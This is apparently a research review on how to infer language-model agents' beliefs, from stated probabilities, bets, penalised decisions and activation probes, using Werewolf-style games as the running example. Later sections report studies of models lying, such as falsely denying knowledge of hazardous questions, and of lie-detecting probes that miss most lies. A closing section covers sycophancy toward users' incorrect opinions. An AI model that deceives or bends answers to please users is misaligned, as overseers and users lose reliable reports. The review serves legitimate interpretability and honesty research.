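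A flexible enough formula could fit almost any data, so the important test is whether *z* predicts answers that the researchers held back. They estimated the formula's parameters on one set of cases. On new cases, they inferred *z* from the three probability answers alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred *z* from the decisions alone and used it to predict the probability answers. They measured success by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing gives a concordance of 0.5.

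Highly capable models had a concordance of about 0.8 to 0.95, and *z* explained between 60% and 90% of the variation in their answers. Weaker models were much less predictable. Adding a second hidden number did not noticeably improve the predictions. For the best models, a formula fitted to two kinds of decision in two subject areas fairly accurately predicted the remaining kind of decision in the remaining area.

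This is good evidence that "belief" is a useful description of how strong models answer such questions, but it covers a narrow range of behaviour. The model was reading someone else's game and making hypothetical decisions, so it had no teammates to protect and no suspicion to avoid. It also never took the role of a werewolf. The researchers have not shown that the method extends beyond one-off decisions, and they leave that to future work.

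### How good is a stated probability?

The same method can test how well a single question measures the belief. Smolin and Wilder predicted each of the other 15 answers twice, once from the stated probability alone and once from all the remaining answers, and compared how far each prediction beat chance. For example, chance concordance is 0.50, so if the full set gave 0.90 and the stated probability alone gave 0.87, the stated probability would provide 0.37/0.40, or 93%, of the available predictive value. This share was over 90% for the best models and much lower for weak ones.

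However, a number can rank cases well without being on the same scale as the model's decisions. Weaker models often needed a higher *z* to accept a bet than to take the same action when the prompt gave them a probability threshold. Inferring their beliefs from the bets would therefore produce estimates that were too low. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Terra, came closest to the instructed thresholds and showed little effect of framing.

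Given these results, an agent that says 60% and then turns down a bet at two to one may still have a belief that guides its bets, if it reliably becomes more willing to accept as its stated probability rises. It has broken the rule for maximising expected points, but it may be averse to risk, or may not convert its belief into a decision in the way the experimenter expects.

### Reasoning changes the belief being measured

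A report and a decision are also harder to compare if the agent reasons separately about each, because its probability estimates can vary with the reasoning that precedes them. In Smolin and Wilder's branching test of Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, about half of the variation in estimates was associated with differences in that reasoning. The reasoning prompt did not ask for a number, so that the reasoning would inform the later answers without determining them.

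A second version sampled 20 pieces of reasoning per case and asked all 16 questions after each one. Sharing the reasoning generally improved the match between probability answers and decisions, sometimes greatly. It is therefore better to let Ada reason first, copy the result, and ask one copy for a probability and another for a vote.

Repeating the procedure with new reasoning each time shows how much Ada's belief depends on the particular reasoning generated. Branching at several points in one piece of reasoning would show when the belief changed.

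### Bets that contradict stated beliefs

Other researchers have found much worse agreement between beliefs and actions. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, asked seven models questions that had opened on the forecasting site Metaculus after the models' training data ended. They measured each model's confidence from its stated probability and from its next-token probabilities. They then showed the model the market's probability and asked it to bet according to its own beliefs.

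The best bet depends on the payoff rule. Suppose a model believes an event has probability *p*, and a contract that pays 1 if the event happens sells for a price *m* below *p*. To maximise expected winnings, the model should stake everything on "yes", so the bet reveals only that *p* is above *m*. Under logarithmic utility, where each doubling of wealth is worth the same, it should stake a share (*p* − *m*)/(1 − *m*) of its money. If *p* is 0.7 and the price is 0.5, it should stake 40%, and an observer can calculate *p* from the stake and the price.

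The models' beliefs could not be inferred from their bets. No model bet on the side favoured by its measured belief more than 79% of the time in any setting, and the GPT models often bet against it more than half the time. With logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the best bet than a bet of zero would have been. Poor arithmetic is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because most models could bet correctly on a fair coin. Each model also tended to choose the same side under both payoff rules, which suggests that the bets depended on something stable other than the measured belief.

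The market price is one possible explanation for bets that don't match stated beliefs. The models saw the price when they bet but not when they stated their beliefs, and the prompt described the market as fair. A model might reasonably infer that the price was right and drop its own estimate, and then neither side of the bet would look better. Asking for the probability again after revealing the price would test this. Small random changes in a model's estimate can also reverse the favoured side when the estimate is close to the price.

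Pal and colleagues think two broader explanations both play a part. The methods of measuring confidence may miss the belief that the model acts on, or the model may have no fixed confidence at all. Good calibration did not guarantee consistency with behaviour. Stated confidence and confidence measured by repeated sampling had similar calibration errors (0.13 and 0.12), but their average consistency with behaviour was 0.36 and 0.61, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A study that uses elicited beliefs to explain actions should therefore check both how accurate the beliefs are and how well they predict actions.

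Pal and colleagues' results conflict with Smolin and Wilder's partly because the two papers define agreement between beliefs and actions differently. Pal and colleagues require each bet to fall on the correct side of a price, while Smolin and Wilder estimate each decision's threshold from the data and test whether stronger beliefs make action more likely. A cautious agent can do badly on the first, stricter test and still do well on the second. The models also differ, since Pal and colleagues used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and smaller open models, all much less capable than GPT-5.6 Terra.

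Agents with similar beliefs can also bet very differently. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four models made similar forecasts for the tournament's 104 matches but differed sharply in betting discipline. Inferring their beliefs from the bets alone would have exaggerated their disagreement about football. Bets can still add information to yes/no answers. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025), three models predicted whether other models would answer maths and logic questions correctly. Their bets, made in a fictional currency, gave a signal of confidence that yes/no answers lacked, though asking for a probability is a more direct way to measure confidence.

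### Decisions under penalties

An experimenter can also vary the cost of a mistake and see whether the agent becomes more careful. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, let models either answer a question or abstain. A correct answer earned one point, a wrong one lost *λ* points and abstaining scored zero. With confidence *c*, the expected score for answering is *c* − (1 − *c*)*λ*, so a model should answer only if

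*c* ≥ *λ*/(1 + *λ*).

The confidence threshold for answering is 50% for a penalty of one point, 91% for ten and 99% for a hundred. Yet the models almost never abstained, even at the highest penalties. Their stated confidence barely changed as the penalty rose, and telling them to use it when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

The resulting loss is one measure of the belief-action gap, which is how far an agent's action falls short of the best action given its belief. If a model is 70% confident and the penalty for a wrong answer is ten points, answering has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3, so the model loses an expected 2.3 points by answering instead of abstaining. Other researchers calculate such losses from beliefs decoded from activations instead of stated beliefs.

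On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, each of the ten models made the best choice given its own stated confidence between 12% and 62% of the time when the penalty was ten points or more. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest rate, probably because it was so overconfident. Its average confidence was 85%, and it often claimed to be sure enough to justify answering. A model's decisions can therefore agree closely with its stated beliefs even when those beliefs are very poor.

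Wang and colleagues found that every model would have scored better if a program had applied the threshold to its stated confidence. They take this as a sign that the models had useful information about their own uncertainty and did not use it. But on this exam, all ten models would still have scored below zero, the score for abstaining on every question. Much of the improvement therefore came from answering less often, so the improvement is weak evidence that the stated confidence was informative.

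An action is evidence of an agent's belief only if the agent would have acted differently with another belief. If a model answers under a hundred-point penalty, an observer who assumes it is maximizing its expected score would conclude that it was at least 99% sure. More likely, the model had learned to answer regardless of the penalty. Yamin and colleagues' tests would miss this, because an agent that always takes the same action violates neither sufficiency nor the weak form of monotonicity. Before inferring Ada's beliefs from her votes, an experimenter should check that her votes change in response to strong evidence about Ben and also in response to a change in the penalty for error.

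### Confidence as commitment

Models abstain more readily when they decide whether to abstain in a separate step. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question and state their confidence without knowing what would come next. In a later prompt, they saw their answer again and chose either to give it to a user or to say "I don't know". They abstained between 4% and 83% of the time, depending on the model and the questions.

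Kumaran compared how well stated confidence predicted whether the model stood by its answer with how well it predicted whether the answer was right. For the first, he used the probability that a randomly chosen answer the model stood by had higher confidence than a randomly chosen answer it withdrew. For the second, he used the same measure with right and wrong answers. Stated confidence predicted the model's choice better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and answer format. The difference was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations with reasoning models. Next-token probabilities predicted both about equally well.

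Stated confidence may measure the chance of being right even if it predicts a model's choices better than it predicts whether its answers are correct. For example, if a perfectly calibrated model stands by an answer exactly when its confidence is above 50%, its confidence predicts its choices perfectly. But its confidence can't predict correctness perfectly, because one in five of the answers it gives 80% confidence will be wrong.

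Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that next-token probabilities could predict in the four models that did not reason before answering. In those models, next-token probabilities were the best available guide to correctness. The remaining part of stated confidence still predicted commitment (median 0.64, where chance is 0.5) but not correctness (median 0.49). He concludes that stated confidence includes a readiness to commit that is separate from evidence that the answer is right.

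A stable but mistaken belief could produce the same pattern. For example, a model that overrates its knowledge of medieval history will state too much confidence in its history answers and stand by too many of them. The excess confidence will predict its choices but not its accuracy. On this reading, the model reports and acts on what it believes, but the belief is wrong. Kumaran accepts that a confidence report need not be accurate to count as one.

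Varying the penalty for errors could help show whether stated confidence is a belief about correctness or a readiness to commit. As the penalty rises, the model should become less willing to commit, and its stated confidence should fall too if it reflects that readiness but stay the same if it is a belief about correctness. Wang and colleagues' experiment had the right structure but can't settle the question, because neither the models' confidence nor their decisions changed much.

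How much the result matters depends on what the experimenter wants to learn. If Ada's stated confidence predicts what Ada will do, it is a good measure of belief in the interpretationist sense, even if it is a poor guide to who the werewolves are. Ada's accuracy is not a test of whether the report is sincere.

Kumaran also looked inside two Gemma models for the source of the commitment. In Gemma 4 31B, an activation probe applied just after the model had answered, before it saw the prompt offering the choice, predicted whether it would commit or abstain with a score of 0.94 on the same scale as before, compared with 0.66 for whether the answer was right. Kumaran then changed the activations along a direction linked to stated confidence but not to next-token probabilities, which changed how often the model abstained. This evidence comes closer to meeting Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion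 of use than a correlation between reports and choices can, although it comes from one model on one set of questions.

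## Reading beliefs from a model's activations

Kumaran used an activation probe, a classifier trained on a model's hidden state, to predict what the model was about to do. Other researchers train the same kind of classifier to find out what information about the game is in a model's activations when the agent chooses its move. The agent never reads a question, so the wording of a question cannot influence the result. Outside researchers can use this method only on open models, because companies do not expose the activations of closed models such as GPT-5.

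### Building an activation probe

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether a villager's activations reveal that Ben is a werewolf. The experimenter first runs several thousand games with random roles and pauses each one just before a villager votes. As the model processes the last token of the prompt, a program records the activations in one of the middle layers, which form a list *h* of several thousand numbers. Researchers usually read the last token because the model's next word depends on the activations at that position.

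The engine's log supplies a label for each game, 1 if Ben is a werewolf and 0 if not. The experimenter then fits a list of weights *w*, one for each number in *h*, and a constant *b*, so that

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*·*h* + *b*)))

is close to 1 in games where Ben is a werewolf and close to 0 in the others. Here *w*·*h* is the weighted sum of the activations. Fitting changes only *w* and *b* and leaves the language model as it was.

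A classifier with thousands of weights can memorise its training games, so the experimenter has to test it on new ones. Sobotka and colleagues fitted theirs on 65% of their games, used 15% to choose settings such as the layer, and tested on the remaining 20%. In Werewolf, all the activations should come from villagers, because a werewolf's instructions already contain the answer.

The last step is to fit the same kind of classifier to the raw record of the game, with every vote and accusation coded as a number. The model's input includes the whole transcript, so its activations may encode little more than the transcript, and the inference about who is guilty may happen in the classifier rather than in the model. If the raw record gives equally good predictions, the accuracy of the classifier fitted to the activations does not show that the model inferred anything.

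### What a story character believes

In early work of this kind, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave the model Mistral 7B short stories. In one, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, which a coworker then swaps for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version of the story but not in the other. A statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" followed the story. For each attention head (a component that moves information between words), the researchers trained one classifier to predict whether the statement was true and another to predict whether Noor believed it.

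The activations of many attention heads showed whether the statement was true. Most heads were no better than chance at showing what the character Noor believed, but a group in the middle layers reached over 80% accuracy. The activations therefore distinguished Noor's belief from the pitcher's actual state.

Zhu and colleagues then tried steering, adding a chosen direction to the activations while the model answers. They took the direction from a classifier's weights and pushed the model towards "the character believes this, but it is false". Mistral's accuracy on questions about false beliefs rose from 33% to 66%, while its accuracy on true beliefs fell from 95% to 85%. Random directions had almost no effect. In a DeepSeek model, accuracy on false beliefs rose from 47% to 74%, but the share of stories for which it got both the true-belief and false-belief versions right rose only from 37%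 to 38%. Steering seems to have made the DeepSeek model more likely to call characters mistaken, but no better at telling when they were.

In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced how a model looks up a character's belief. They studied Llama 3 70B and two other models on stories in which two characters each fill a container with a different drink. They proposed that the model labels characters, containers and drinks by their order of appearance. When asked what a character believes, the model first finds the position of the right drink, such as "second", and then looks up which drink is in that position.

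They tested this by copying activations at the last token from a second story into the original. The correct answer was coffee in the original story and tea in the second, which had different drinks and introduced the characters in the opposite order. If the copied activations contained the drink itself, the model should now answer "tea". If they contained only its position, the model should answer "beer", the other drink in the original story. Copying between layers 34 and 52 produced "beer", and copying after layer 56 produced "tea". Decoding alone could not have shown this, because the test required the theory to predict an answer that was wrong for both stories. But the test used only 80 cases, all of which the model normally answered correctly. The stories were also simpler than Werewolf, because a character either knows what is in a container or doesn't, while a Werewolf player has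 to weigh uncertain evidence.

### Activations against reports in three games

Sobotka and colleagues studied players who do have to infer hidden states. They used Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in three games. In the matrix games, two players repeatedly choose between two actions, and the model has to infer how often its opponent plays each one. The poker game is a three-player version of Kuhn poker, a simplified form of poker. This version has 20 cards and up to three rounds of betting. In The Chameleon, every player except one, the chameleon, knows a secret word. Each player says one word related to it, and then they vote on who the chameleon is.

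The researchers trained probes on the model's activations and compared their accuracy with that of the model's own answers about the same hidden state of the game. The probes were more accurate in four of the five comparisons: the opponent's strategy and the equilibrium (the pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing strategy alone) in the matrix games, an opponent's card in poker, and the identity of the chameleon. The pattern was the same when the researchers presented the matrix games as business decisions and the chameleon as a corporate spy.

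The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, where asking the model worked better. Instead of training a classifier for this case, the researchers used a much cruder method, measuring how closely the model's activations aligned with its own internal vector for each candidate word. They say they did not train a classifier because words, unlike cards, have no natural order. A simpler obstacle is that each word was the secret in only one of the 1,168 games, so a classifier would never have seen the test words during training.

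This exception suggests caution about the other four results. In those comparisons, the activation probes learned from hundreds or thousands of games with known answers, while the model answered without this training. A trained classifier can correct a constant bias, such as the model always underestimating its opponent's card. The probes also did better than always guessing the most common answer, so they learned more than how often each answer occurs. A fairer comparison would use the same training games to fit a correction to the model's reports.

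The researchers also compared the activation probe with a classifier given the raw record of past actions and payoffs, using Llama in the matrix games. For the opponent's strategy, the classifier did nearly as well as the probe, since the answer is close to a simple count. For the equilibrium and the opponent's type, the classifier was no better than chance, while the probe did much better. The researchers conclude that the model itself had made the inference. A second check penalised classifiers that need many examples to learn the answer, and the activations from Llama's best layer still shortened the encoding of the opponent's type by 46%.

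This is reasonable evidence, but a linear classifier on the raw record is a weak baseline because it cannot multiply one input by another. A model's activations contain many such products, whether or not the model uses them to infer the opponent's type. Giving the raw record to a more flexible classifier would be a harder test.

### More steps, less accurate beliefs

Accuracy fell when the models had to combine several inferences. The opponent was one of two types, and the number of steps needed to tell them apart varied. In the one-step version, the prompt gave each type's probability of playing A, so the model only had to compare those probabilities with the opponent's past actions. In the two-step version, each type had one strategy for red rounds and another for blue rounds. In the three-step version, the prompt gave only each type's payoffs, so the model first had to work out how each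 type would play.

Activation probes on the larger models identified the type more than 75% of the time with one step but less than 65% with two. With three steps, accuracy stayed level or fell further, in some cases almost to the 50% expected from guessing. The models' reports became less accurate too. A classifier that could also detect nonlinear patterns showed the same decline, so the linear probes were not simply missing information encoded nonlinearly.

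When every version of the prompt included the payoffs, both models chose the best response to the opponent's true type more often with three steps than with one, although the type was hardest to decode with three. With three steps, Llama chose the best response 94% of the time and Qwen 86%. The models may have responded directly to the payoffs and past actions without first identifying the type. Failure to decode a belief is therefore not evidence that the agent will play badly.

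These prompts required an immediate answer. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason in writing first, reported the opponent's type more accurately with two steps than with one, presumably because the second pair of strategies gave them more evidence. The decline may therefore be better evidence of what a model can infer without written reasoning than of what agents can infer when they reason before they move.

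The same study found that the opponent's first and last actions were the easiest to decode from Llama's activations in round 15, and the actions from the middle rounds were the hardest. If Werewolf agents show the same pattern, accusations from the second day may be harder to decode than those from the first.

### The cost of not using a decoded belief

Sobotka and colleagues measured the value of the decoded beliefs by calculating what a program would have earned if it had acted on them. Suppose action A earns 6 points if the opponent plays A and 2 if the opponent plays B, while action B always earns 3. If the decoded probability that the opponent will play A is 0.7, action A has an expected payoff of 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8 points. This is more than the 3 points from action B, so the program plays A.

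Playing this way would have raised the model's expected payoff in about 95% of 1,000 matrix games. But this figure counts small gains along with large ones. The researchers compared the program with the probabilities the model gave to both actions, so even a model that chose the better action 99% of the time would have gained slightly by always choosing it.

The size of the loss is more informative. On a scale where choosing at random scores 0 and playing with full knowledge of the opponent's strategy scores 1, Llama scored 0.34. Acting on the decoded belief would have closed 96% of the gap between that score and 1, raising its score to about 0.98. The conclusion was the same when the researchers used only the model's most likely action.

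This large loss shows that Llama failed to use information in its prompt, not that it had a hidden insight. The belief in this test was about the opponent's strategy, which can be estimated almost as well from a count of past actions as from the activations. A preference for the letter A caused part of the loss. Llama often gave the better action a probability above 0.9 when it was called A, but a much lower and less consistent probability when it was called B. The preference stayed with the letter when the researchers swapped the labels.

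GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model, did much better at the same game. Acting on its stated beliefs would have raised its expected payoff in only 8.5% of games with two actions, but in 28.1% of games with three.

The researchers also used steering to test whether the decoded beliefs affected the models' choices. They pushed the activations towards a particular belief about the opponent and checked whether the model's play shifted towards how it plays when that belief is true. In the matrix games, it did about 70% of the time (chance is 50%). For gpt-oss in poker, the rate was close to chance. It was also close to chance in The Chameleon, but there the researchers steered with the same crude word vectors that had worked badly for decoding.

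### Splitting a bad decision into two parts

An agent may choose poorly because it lacks information or because it fails to act on the information it has. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these causes with a calculation based on regret, the value an agent loses by not choosing the best action.

Suppose Ada's probability that Ben is a werewolf is 0.7. Voting against him is worth 1 if he is a werewolf and −1 if he is not, and sparing him is worth 0. Voting against him has an expected value of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If Ada could learn Ben's role first, she would vote against him only when he was a werewolf, for an expected value of 0.7.

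If Ada spares Ben, her expected regret is 0.7. Of this, 0.4 is the belief-action gap, because she could have gained that much by acting on the belief she already had. The other 0.3 is the value of information, the further gain from knowing Ben's role for certain. In general, if *q*(*s*) is the probability of state *s* and *v*(*s*, *a*) is the value of action *a* in that state, an agent that chooses *a* has

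belief-action gap = maxₓ Σₛ *q*(*s*)*v*(*s*, *x*) − Σₛ *q*(*s*)*v*(*s*, *a*)

value of information = Σₛ *q*(*s*) maxₓ *v*(*s*, *x*) − maxₓ Σₛ *q*(*s*)*v*(*s*, *x*),

where *x* ranges over the possible actions. The two parts always add up to the expected regret.

Okcu and colleagues applied this to gpt-oss 20B in a grid world, a small map on which the agent has to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The prompt showed the whole map at every step. The researchers used activation probes to decode the agent's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They estimated the value of each state from the model's moves, assuming that it tends to move towards states it values more. They did all this twice, once with the model forced to move immediately and once after it had reasoned.

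| Average over 3,194 decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Entropy of the decoded belief | 1.494 | 2.085 |

After reasoning, the model's moves were more consistent with the decoded beliefs, even though those beliefs were less precise. In states not seen in training, the classifiers identified the agent's exact position 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning does not improve decisions simply by giving the model a clearer picture of its surroundings.

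The beliefs may have become less sharp because of where the researchers looked for them. They read the last three tokens of the prompt before reasoning and the last three tokens of the reasoning afterwards. By the end of its reasoning, the model has usually settled on a move, and the final tokens may carry that decision rather than a position on the map. The model can still look back at the map when it needs to, but the classifier reads only those three tokens. Consistent with this explanation, 68% of the model's sentences were about reading the map before its preferred move stopped changing, compared with 29% afterwards.

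A less sharp belief can also narrow the gap without any change in what the agent does. If Ada's probability for Ben falls from 0.7 to 0.5, the expected value of voting against him falls to zero, and the gap for sparing him falls from 0.4 to zero. Part of the large gap before reasoning may also come from errors in the estimated values, which predicted only 29% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45% afterwards. Guessing among four directions would get 25%. Scoring the moves from before and after reasoning with the same beliefs and values would show how much the decisions improved.

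Okcu and colleagues also asked the model about the map at different points in its reasoning. Its preferred move changed 682 times, but in only 14 of those cases did the correctness of its answers about the current state also change. Three times, the agent walked into a wall after correctly reporting that the way was blocked. These cases are only an illustration, but they show that a correct report doesn't guarantee a sensible move.

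### Available information and used information

The main objection to activation probes is that they show only that information is present. A model may encode a fact that has no effect on what it does. A classifier might be able to tell from Ada's activations that Ben is a werewolf even if Ada doesn't believe it.

Sobotka and colleagues reply that their definition of belief doesn't assume that the model uses the information. They define the agent's "internal belief" as the most accurate estimate that a linear classifier can read from the activations just before the action, and they separately measure how well the agent acts on it. They choose a linear classifier because the parts of the model that read these activations also begin with a linear operation, so the next part of the model can easily read whatever the classifier finds. If the model's choice depends on a more complicated representation,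 the agent has still failed to use an accurate estimate that was available to it. Their calculation of lost payoffs doesn't require editing activations, so it holds however the model makes its choice.

This reply supports the claim that the agents could have played better with the information they had, but it gives less support for calling that information a belief. The next part of the model may have access to information that it hasn't learned to use. An unused estimate fails Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use, and an interpretationist wouldn't count it as a belief either if it doesn't help to predict what the agent does. If a researcher can read Ben's role from Ada's activations but she votes against Cleo, the researcher can say that the information was available to her. To say that she knew Ben's role, the researcher needs evidence that the information affected something she did.

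Editing activations can provide such evidence, but a failed edit is hard to interpret. When Okcu and colleagues pushed the activations at the end of the reasoning towards a particular move, the model switched to it 3.6% of the time, no more often than with a random direction. Replacing all the activations in a window of up to 12 tokens with those from another decision made the model choose that decision's move in 20.8% of cases. Editing the text had a much larger effect. Adding a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct changed the move in every case where the model gave less than 70% probability to the move it would eventually make, and in 62.5% of cases where it gave at least 95%. Adding a neutral sentence changed the move in about 10% of cases.

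Editing activations may have a weak effect even if the model uses them, because other layers or earlier tokens may hold the same information. The model can also still use its written reasoning, which the edit leaves in place. The successful edits by Prakash and colleagues are therefore better evidence that a model uses a representation than the failed edits are that it doesn't.

### Why reports can be inaccurate and still predict behaviour

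Sobotka and colleagues found that models' reports were less accurate than their activations, while Smolin and Wilder found that a stated probability is a good measure of the belief behind a strong model's decisions. These findings are compatible because Sobotka and colleagues compared reports with the truth, whereas Smolin and Wilder compared them with the model's other answers.

Suppose Ada says there is a 0.9 chance that Cleo is a werewolf and votes against Cleo, who is innocent. Her report is badly wrong about Cleo but correctly predicts her vote. An activation probe on the same prompt might correctly identify Ben as the werewolf, but that would not help predict Ada's vote. The layer-by-layer results from the matrix games are weak evidence of this difference between what a model reports and what is true, because the models' own reports were easier to decode from their activations than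 the truth was.

The models differed too. Sobotka and colleagues' main results come from open models that answered without reasoning. Smolin and Wilder also found that weaker models' stated probabilities were poor measures. When Sobotka and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning, the reports were much more accurate in almost every task.

Activation probes are not always more accurate than a model's own reports, even in open models. Okcu and colleagues tested both methods in 15 grid-world states on whether each neighbouring cell was a wall. The reports were always right, while the probes were right between 73% and 100% of the time, depending on the direction. But the reports came from a separate call in which the model could look at the map again with that question in mind, so it may not have used the same information when it chose its move.

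### Whether the classifiers work during role-play

Researchers usually train truth classifiers on plain statements, such as facts about cities, but agents in games play characters, often dishonest ones. In a study of historical personas, Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether their classifier still worked when the statements appeared in a chat. In layer 56 of Llama 3.3 70B, it ranked a true statement above a false one 92% of the time. In layers 24 to 30, it did no better than chance. An experimenter who chose the layer using only plain text could easily end up with a classifier that fails in conversation.

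Its scores were also related to behaviour. Models trained on in-character answers defended a false claim about 7% of the time when the claim's score was one standard deviation below average and 27% of the time when it was one above. This link is weak, so one score is little help in predicting whether an agent will stand by a particular claim.

Training can change the classifier's accuracy as well as the model's beliefs. After Open Character Training, which teaches a model a character's outlook more thoroughly, Llama defended the persona's false beliefs 62% of the time. The direction that separated true from false statements also moved far from the original, with an average cosine similarity of 0.40 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Sturgeon and colleagues therefore retrained the classifier for each fine-tuned model, and anyone who fine-tunes agents for a game should do the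 same.

A long conversation can have a similar effect without any training. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a model can represent a claim as factual at the start and as non-factual by the end, or the reverse. The changes affected information relevant to the conversation and left general knowledge mostly stable, which is consistent with the model taking on a role. In Werewolf, the relevant information would include every claim about who is guilty, so a classifier trained on first-day discussions needs to be tested again on third-day discussions.

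Classifiers have detected deception in some games and role-plays. According to *Lies We Can See* (2026), Golechha and Garriga-Alonso used activations to detect deception in a text version of Among Us. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes earlier work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who trained classifiers on honest and deceptive instructions and on role-play, then tested them in more realistic settings such as concealed insider trading.

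Such classifiers often fail on kinds of lie they were not trained on. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) used a benchmark of lies told by four open models. In the hardest part, a model falsely denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question. On Llama 3.3 70B, the benchmark's own classifier ranked a lie above an honest answer only 12% of the time, much worse than chance. A similar classifier at the middle layer ranked the lies well but flagged none of them at the benchmark's threshold.

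Al Zami and colleagues looked for a more general sign of lying in role-play. They had each model play deceptive and honest characters and used the difference between the two groups' average activations as a direction. On three of the four models, this direction ranked lies across the benchmark better than classifiers trained on a single set of lies did, but it failed on Qwen.

But for lies about knowledge, it mostly detected the wording. Suppose Ada and Ben both say "I don't know who the werewolves are", which is true for Ada and false for Ben. When the benchmark's lies and honest denials were likewise the same sentence, the main role-play directions did no better than random ones on Llama and Qwen. A direction based on knowledge worked better. The researchers built it by writing the same denial into the model's reply after questions the model could answer and after questions nobody could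 answer, then taking the difference in activations. This direction separated lies from identical honest denials on two models and narrowly on a third. But when the researchers set thresholds to flag 1% of honest answers, none of the six detectors they tested caught half of the lies on any model.

This test arises naturally in Werewolf, because villagers and werewolves all say "I'm a villager". But a classifier that separates these statements might be detecting the role in the werewolf's instructions rather than the lie. So the experimenter also needs to test the classifier on true statements by werewolves, such as Ben's correct claim that Cleo voted against him yesterday.

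## Agreement with the questioner

Experimenters who can't read a model's activations have to ask it questions, and the way they ask can change the answer. Suppose one copy of Ada reads "How likely is it that Ben is a werewolf?" and another reads "I'm fairly sure it's Ben. How likely do you think it is?" If the second copy gives a higher probability, the cause may be sycophancy, the shifting of an answer further toward what the questioner seems to want than the evidence warrants.

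Questioners can influence an agent without stating an opinion. "What gave Ben away?" presupposes that Ben is guilty. *SWAY* (2026) found sycophancy in response to such presuppositions across six models, in moral judgments, preferences and debates. "Are you sure?" suggests that the first answer was wrong. The questioner may also claim to be an expert. The agent may also notice that it is in an experiment and give the answer it thinks will score well.

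### When agreement is reasonable

A questioner's opinion can be evidence. Suppose an agent knows that one of two suspects, A and B, is guilty, and gives odds of 4:1 that it was A, a probability of 80%. The questioner then hints that it was B. If the questioner is twice as likely to give this hint when B is guilty as when A is, the hint should halve the odds to 2:1, or 67% for A. An agent that reports 30% has moved by 50 points, of which 13 are justified and 37 are excess.

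The size of the excess depends on how strong the hint is as evidence. A report of 30% would be fully rational if the hint were worth a factor of 9.3. An agent might have good reason to value it that highly, because whoever asks the players of a Werewolf game about their suspicions probably set up the game and knows the roles.

In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) try to separate the two parts of the shift. They asked models for probabilities in three tasks, such as predicting how a conversation would end. Each question came in three versions. One contained no opinion, one said that a named third party believed in a certain outcome, and one said "I believe" instead. The third party's opinion should be about as informative as the user's, so the researchers count any further shift in the "I believe" version as sycophancy.

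The shifts here are in log-odds. For Llama 3.2 1B, the third party's opinion had almost no effect (−0.04), but replacing the third party with the user added 1.16, which multiplies the odds by 3.2. For GPT-4o mini, the third party's opinion accounted for 0.32 and the user added only 0.08. Comparing only the first and last versions would have attributed GPT-4o mini's whole shift of 0.40 to sycophancy, when only about a fifth of it depended on who held the opinion.

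The third-party version is an imperfect control. A user who wrote the question may know more about the case than a stranger called Emma, so some of the extra shift could be reasonable. But the researchers point out that mentioning only one person's opinion may hint at what the user thinks, in which case the control already includes some of the sycophancy.

BASIL also compares the models' answers with a Bayesian standard. The researchers asked each model for its initial probability of an outcome, and for how probable a piece of evidence would be if the outcome did occur and if it did not. They used these answers to calculate what the model should believe after seeing the evidence. The comparison shows whether agreeing with the user took the model further from what its own probabilities implied, but not how much weight the user's opinion deserved, because the calculation leaves that opinion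 out. Agreement usually increased the error when the model had already overreacted to the evidence, and usually reduced it when the model had underreacted.

Sycophancy can make an agent's reports look better. Sobotka and colleagues found that agents increasingly underreact as a game goes on. A hint in the right direction could therefore improve Ada's late scores even if she had inferred nothing more from the game.

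An experimenter can also fix in advance how much evidence a hint provides. For example, if the experimenter tells Ada that a coin toss decided which suspect the questioner would name, the hint provides no evidence, and any shift toward it is excess. Some of that shift might still come from the name being prominent in the prompt. The experimenter could check this by having the coin toss choose a name that nobody endorses.

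### Opinions and challenges

A user's opinion can have a large effect on a model's answers even when the user gives no support for it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven small models multiple-choice questions along with a user's incorrect belief about the answer. The models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four options.

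The researchers also looked at which answer Llama 3.1 8B favoured at each layer. Without the user's opinion in the prompt, the model developed a preference for the correct answer in the middle and later layers, but when the opinion was included, that preference never became strong and the user's answer dominated from about layer 19. A leading question may therefore affect what an activation probe measures, as well as the answer the model gives.

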